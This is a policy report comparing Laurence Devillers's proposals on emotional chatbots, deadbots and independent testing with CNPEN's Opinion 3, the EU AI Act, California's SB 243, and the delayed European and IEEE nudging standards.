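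Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects such people against the worst cases. It bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even without deception. It would cover a talking doll that dared a child to climb out of a window, but probably not one that a child merely preferred to other children.

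Article 5(1)(b) does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, so it may not cover a healthy, financially comfortable adult who has nobody to talk to, even though the Amazon patent that outraged Devillers targeted sad and isolated people. Such a person would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which requires proof of a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

Recommendations 11 and 12 deal with "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a particular dead person. CNPEN describes a young Canadian man who used the language model GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. He found it most mysterious that the program seemed to perceive emotions. In 2018, a Japanese company took a more cautious approach, offering bereaved families a robot with a printed mask of the dead person's face. The robot used only recorded speech and gestures and worked for 49 days, the traditional mourning period.

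The committee asked legislators to adopt specific rules, but only once there had been a wide public debate. The rules should cover the dead person's consent, the reuse of their data, the chatbot's name and vocabulary, and how long it may operate. Consent is especially difficult because the dead cannot withdraw it. The limit on operating time is the part of Opinion 3 closest to Devillers's idea of a machine that disconnects.

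The AI Act has no specific rules on deadbots, and the EU's data protection regulation does not protect the data of the dead, although French law lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data after they die. The duty to disclose is of little use here, since the Canadian man had set up the chatbot himself and knew that his girlfriend was dead.

### Does telling people help?

CNPEN's Opinion 3 says that clear information makes users realise sooner that they are talking to a machine, but concedes that some become emotionally involved anyway, so "merely informing the user cannot be sufficient". Joshua Krook goes further in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), arguing that labels may raise trust in a chatbot. That is plausible, since a chatbot that discloses that it is a machine may seem honest in other respects too. An experiment like Bad Nudge could test this by giving such a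 notice to only half of the participants.

Disclosure is still worthwhile because it protects people from fraudsters who pass a chatbot off as a bank clerk or a lover, and because no one can consent to a machine's influence without knowing that a machine is involved. But disclosure addresses deception, and people can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

More recent proposals therefore concentrate on design. The French commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities, which a minister had requested in February 2026, published its report on 10 November after 55 hearings. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* summarises its findings that excessive anthropomorphism and flattery, especially in AI companions, create a risk of emotional dependence, and that protection should not be left to users or the people around them. Opinion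 3 had also put duties on manufacturers, but several of these duties only required telling users something and left the rest to the users.

According to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026), the commission's 18 recommendations include strict limits on excessive flattery and anthropomorphism from the design stage. Consumer systems would also have to pass a multidisciplinary risk assessment before going on sale. If lawmakers adopted the limits on flattery and anthropomorphism, they would give Recommendation 1 the force it lacks in the AI Act.

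It is less clear how far the limits should go. The CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with the commission's co-chair Serena Villata, introduces the report as a call to remove all affective bias from these systems. Taken literally, that would rule out some of the companion robots Devillers wants for old people. A ban on "excessive" traits could allow them, but someone would have to decide what counts as excessive, and the Bad Nudge team's measurements are still too rough to base that decision on.

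Villata was a member of CNPEN from 2019, which may help explain why the two texts share concerns. Devillers is not one of the commission's nine members, and the overlap does not show that Opinion 3 influenced the commission's report.

California's SB 243, which Devillers presented as a better model than the AI Act, contains no general duty to prevent emotional dependence, although she described it as having one. It requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

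This reminder is the nearest legal equivalent to the machine she imagined in 2018, but her machine would have switched itself off, while the Californian reminder lets teenagers decide whether to stop. According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, 92% of teenagers say they already spend more time on these tools than they would like.

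## Who did she think should test and certify these systems?

A few days before the 2018 hearing, Devillers read in Le Monde that the big technology companies were doing most of the work on the ethics of AI. She told the deputies that this offended her because it meant the people who create these systems also evaluate them. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, she thought manufacturers often put economic returns first and had not taken the time to consider how their inventions affect society.

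Devillers complained that companies both write the criteria and apply them. Having an independent laboratory test a chatbot against its manufacturer's own criteria would address only the second complaint. The AI Act specifies who checks a product before sale, but leaves much of the detail of what they check to committees that write technical standards.

### An observatory open to the public

Devillers proposed an interdisciplinary observatory where doctoral researchers would work together and citizens and school classes could visit at certain times. She wanted the research to be continuous, because she regards ethics as a process that has to keep up with how people use machines. She suggested studying the problems that had already appeared in Japan with products like Gatebox.

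Part of the purpose was to teach. Devillers takes a machine apart and rebuilds it to show people that it is only a machine, and she complained that phone manufacturers seal their products so owners cannot do the same. She did not propose giving the observatory power to keep a product off the market.

She also wanted an intelligent tool that could test conversational machines and adapt as they changed. But she wondered whether using systems to monitor other systems would just stack one on top of another, and she insisted that people stay involved. She expected this to create new jobs, such as ethicist and data trainer.

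In Opinion 3, CNPEN asked developers to keep a chatbot's architecture, data and dialogue strategies open to audit (Design Principle 4). It also asked for control mechanisms where people use chatbots at work (Recommendation 10) and for new methods of evaluating systems already in use (Research Question 10). The committee wanted public authorities to evaluate chatbots' short-term effects and support society-wide experiments on the long-term ones. Of these proposals, this role for public authorities is the closest to Devillers's observatory.

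The research question remains more relevant than the design principle. When CNPEN wrote, most chatbots followed strategies set in advance by their developers, which an auditor could read. A chatbot built on a large language model has no such set of rules, so an auditor has to observe what it does in conversation.

### Labels and benchmarks

In April 2021, days after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Devillers welcomed the proposal in *3 questions to Laurence Devillers*, an interview on the website of the French AI company Preligens. She said the three keys to trustworthy AI were respecting a legal framework, anticipating ethical risks and checking that systems are robust, but she did not say who should do the checking.

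She had also suggested an ethics index to help companies and users choose between products, but in 2025 she told DirectIndustry e-Magazine that nothing had come of it. She called standards essential for selling products that comply with the law and can carry labels certifying that they do, but she saw few industrial companies taking an interest in them.

This seems to conflict with the distrust of labels she had expressed to the Paris councillors a year earlier. The two positions are compatible if a label expires when the product changes, though she has not set out such a scheme.

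Her main criticism of current testing was that it relies on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and rarely on interactive use in real situations. She said that universities and the CEA evaluate models but that large companies don't have the time. That is too sweeping, since developers of the leading models routinely publish test results, although many of these come from benchmarks.

She praised a study in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, asked several chatbots 300 questions about Ukraine and traced the sources of their answers. The study was independent, as she wants testing to be, but its fixed list of questions is itself a kind of benchmark.

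### Who checks a product under the AI Act?

Providers will check most high-risk systems themselves. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a company that sells recruitment software examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024), a report on workshops the industry association ran with AFNOR, describes outside examination as the rule for every high-risk system, but the final Act requires it for only a minority of them.

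Emotion recognition falls under this exception, along with other biometric systems. Its provider may choose self-assessment only after fully applying harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. Otherwise the provider must have the system examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body reviews the provider's quality management and documentation, and can ask for the training data and run its own tests. Its certificate lasts for up to four years. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

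A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but the presumption is so useful that Ho-Dac, writing in AfIA's *Bulletin No 120* (2023), calls such standards "quasi-regulatory". She adds that following one does not relieve the provider of responsibility.

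For emotion recognition, a harmonised standard also makes the outside examination optional. Finishing the standards would therefore reduce the independent checking that Devillers asked for in 2018. A good standard could partly make up for this by requiring realistic tests, but the company would still be assessing its own system.

The table shows who will check four products once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

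| Product | Who checks it before sale? |
|---|---|
| Software that detects anger in customers' voices and fully follows harmonised standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| The same software, if it follows the standards only in part or none exist | A notified body |
| A chatbot that selects job applicants | The provider |
| A companion chatbot that works from typed text | Nobody, under the AI Act |

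An ordinary chatbot has to meet the transparency rules, but its provider does not need a certificate or a declaration of conformity. The developer of the general-purpose model behind it may have separate duties to test that model, but those duties do not require anyone to study how a lonely user is doing after six months with a particular companion chatbot.

The Act partly addresses Devillers's worry about products that change after a test. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, and the provider must monitor the system for as long as it is in use. However, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The provider also does the monitoring itself, and these rules do not apply to the companion chatbot in the table.

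### The late standards

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards. The Commission's draft request set a deadline of 31 January 2025.

The committee was far behind by the end of that year. The December 2025 issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish, reports that the first of the requested documents, on quality management, had only just reached public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. Comments closed on 22 January 2026.

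A logging standard led by the international bodies ISO and IEC was also open for comment until 10 February 2026. JTC 21 planned to send out two parts of a framework for trustworthy AI and a standard on the conformity assessments in Article 43 by the end of that month. There were no working drafts yet on datasets or bias. The cybersecurity text needed extensive rewriting because the Commission had found that it did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

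These were planned dates, and JTC 21 had already missed earlier ones. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. After public enquiry, the committee still has to deal with the comments and get the text approved, and the standard has no special legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. An early draft of the trustworthiness framework drew more than 2,000 comments.

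Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives JTC 21 more time to write the standards. If the standards for emotion recognition are still missing then, providers will need notified bodies to assess their emotion recognition systems.

### Devillers and the nudging standards

Devillers has worked on standards herself. In 2018 she told the deputies that she was pushing within IEEE, an international engineering association, for a better definition of nudging by emotional machines. IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), the document that authorised the project, names her as chair of the working group. IEEE expected about thirty active participants and a finished text by August 2019.

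The document defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is broader than Thaler and Sunstein's idea, which requires the other options to stay open. IEEE left out the word "manipulations" when it announced the project that November, in a text reprinted in Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017).

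IEEE announced two other standards on the same day, on fail-safe design and human wellbeing, and has published both. The nudging standard was still a draft in August 2026, and IEEE now lists Sean Dougherty as chair. The draft would require organisations to produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. According to *Wanted*, a call for members from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the standard should also cover how to evaluate the effects of nudges after deployment, which is close to what Devillers wanted from her observatory.

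In France, she co-chaired an expert group on "Ethique/Nudging" at AFNOR, according to her author page at the think tank Futuribles. AFNOR's AI commission represents French participants in JTC 21, so her group had a way to reach the European committee.

JTC 21 did take up nudging. BSI's *AI-enhanced Nudging*, a notice from the British standards body, describes an early proposal in which companies would assess their own risks, outsiders could audit them and monitoring would continue after release. The rationale was that AI-enhanced nudges are too subtle and widespread for laws to control easily. The proposal excluded nudges that a designer had built into a fixed interface, because responsibility for those is direct. The standard might therefore not have covered the robot in the Bad Nudge experiments, which followed a script.

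A European project with nearly the same scope ended in October 2022, according to the standards catalogue Genorma. The subject then returned as a joint project with ISO and IEC, numbered 25029. The abstract in ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* lists definitions, guidelines, requirements and indicators, but no longer mentions audits by outsiders. In Germany, public comment on the draft closed on 7 September 2026, and reading it cost at least €76.70, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

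The Estonian standards body's entry for this draft, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), does not link it to any directive or regulation, so a company that followed the draft would not be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

The published descriptions of the draft don't name its authors. Enrico Panai, an AI ethicist based in France, includes it in the standards work he describes in StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai*, and his stated aim of protecting vulnerable people matches Devillers's. Her group may have contributed, given her place at AFNOR, but that place doesn't prove it did. The same is true of another JTC 21 draft, which sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists, an occupation she predicted in 2018.

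### Who writes the standards?

Devillers's complaint about who writes the criteria also applies to the standards if companies dominate the committees. Ho-Dac observed in 2023 that representatives of large technology companies, many of them from outside Europe, made up most of JTC 21's working groups. She added that standards do not go through an open democratic process and that readers usually have to pay for them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued against industry influence in its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*.

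Gornet and Herman (2024) studied the committee for *A peek into European standards making for AI* by attending meetings, collecting information on the participants and interviewing 16 experts. People from large and small companies, and from public and private bodies, had different experiences. But they agreed that the procedures are hard to understand, that too few experts take part, and that geopolitical and economic interests are at stake. Many were very critical of the system.

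Sixteen interviews can show how participants experience the standards process, but not how often a company's wording ends up in a standard. The geopolitical interests, however, are stated openly. Hub France IA writes that the French government tasked AFNOR with promoting standards that serve France's interests.

Defenders of the system reply that only people who build and test AI can write workable technical detail, and that the committee is trying to recruit more widely. StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant* quotes a JTC 21 expert who thought there were too few experts to meet the Commission's request and set up training sessions for newcomers. The committee also has a task group on inclusiveness. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses and children's rights.

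An invitation to help write standards is less useful to people who don't have time to take part. In Hub France IA's workshops, AI suppliers said that small firms could hardly afford to buy and apply the standards, let alone write them. The organisations that use AI had no working knowledge of standards.

Devillers complained in 2025 that industry took too little interest in standards. She and the critics, who seemingly made the opposite charge, may both be right, because large technology companies can afford to send people to meetings for years, while the European manufacturers and small firms that will have to apply the standards mostly stay away.

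### What exists instead of an observatory?

Some European bodies now do parts of what Devillers proposed, though there is no evidence that they took the idea from her. NoLeFa, a consortium of two public bodies, three small companies and a research network, is building facilities for testing AI systems. The February 2025 issue of the ETUC newsletter reports that NoLeFa has formal liaison status with JTC 21. It offers the outside testing that Devillers wanted, but its purpose is to help companies comply with the AI Act, and it does not host school classes to take robots apart.

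Her HUMAAINE chair studies how machines influence more and less vulnerable people, which is closer to the research she had in mind. But the published experiments measured the immediate effect of a conversation on people's answers, while the observatory was meant to follow real use over the years.

Citizens can comment on draft standards during a public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a standards body. But the drafts are technical texts, and Devillers wanted citizens to be in the laboratory with the machines.
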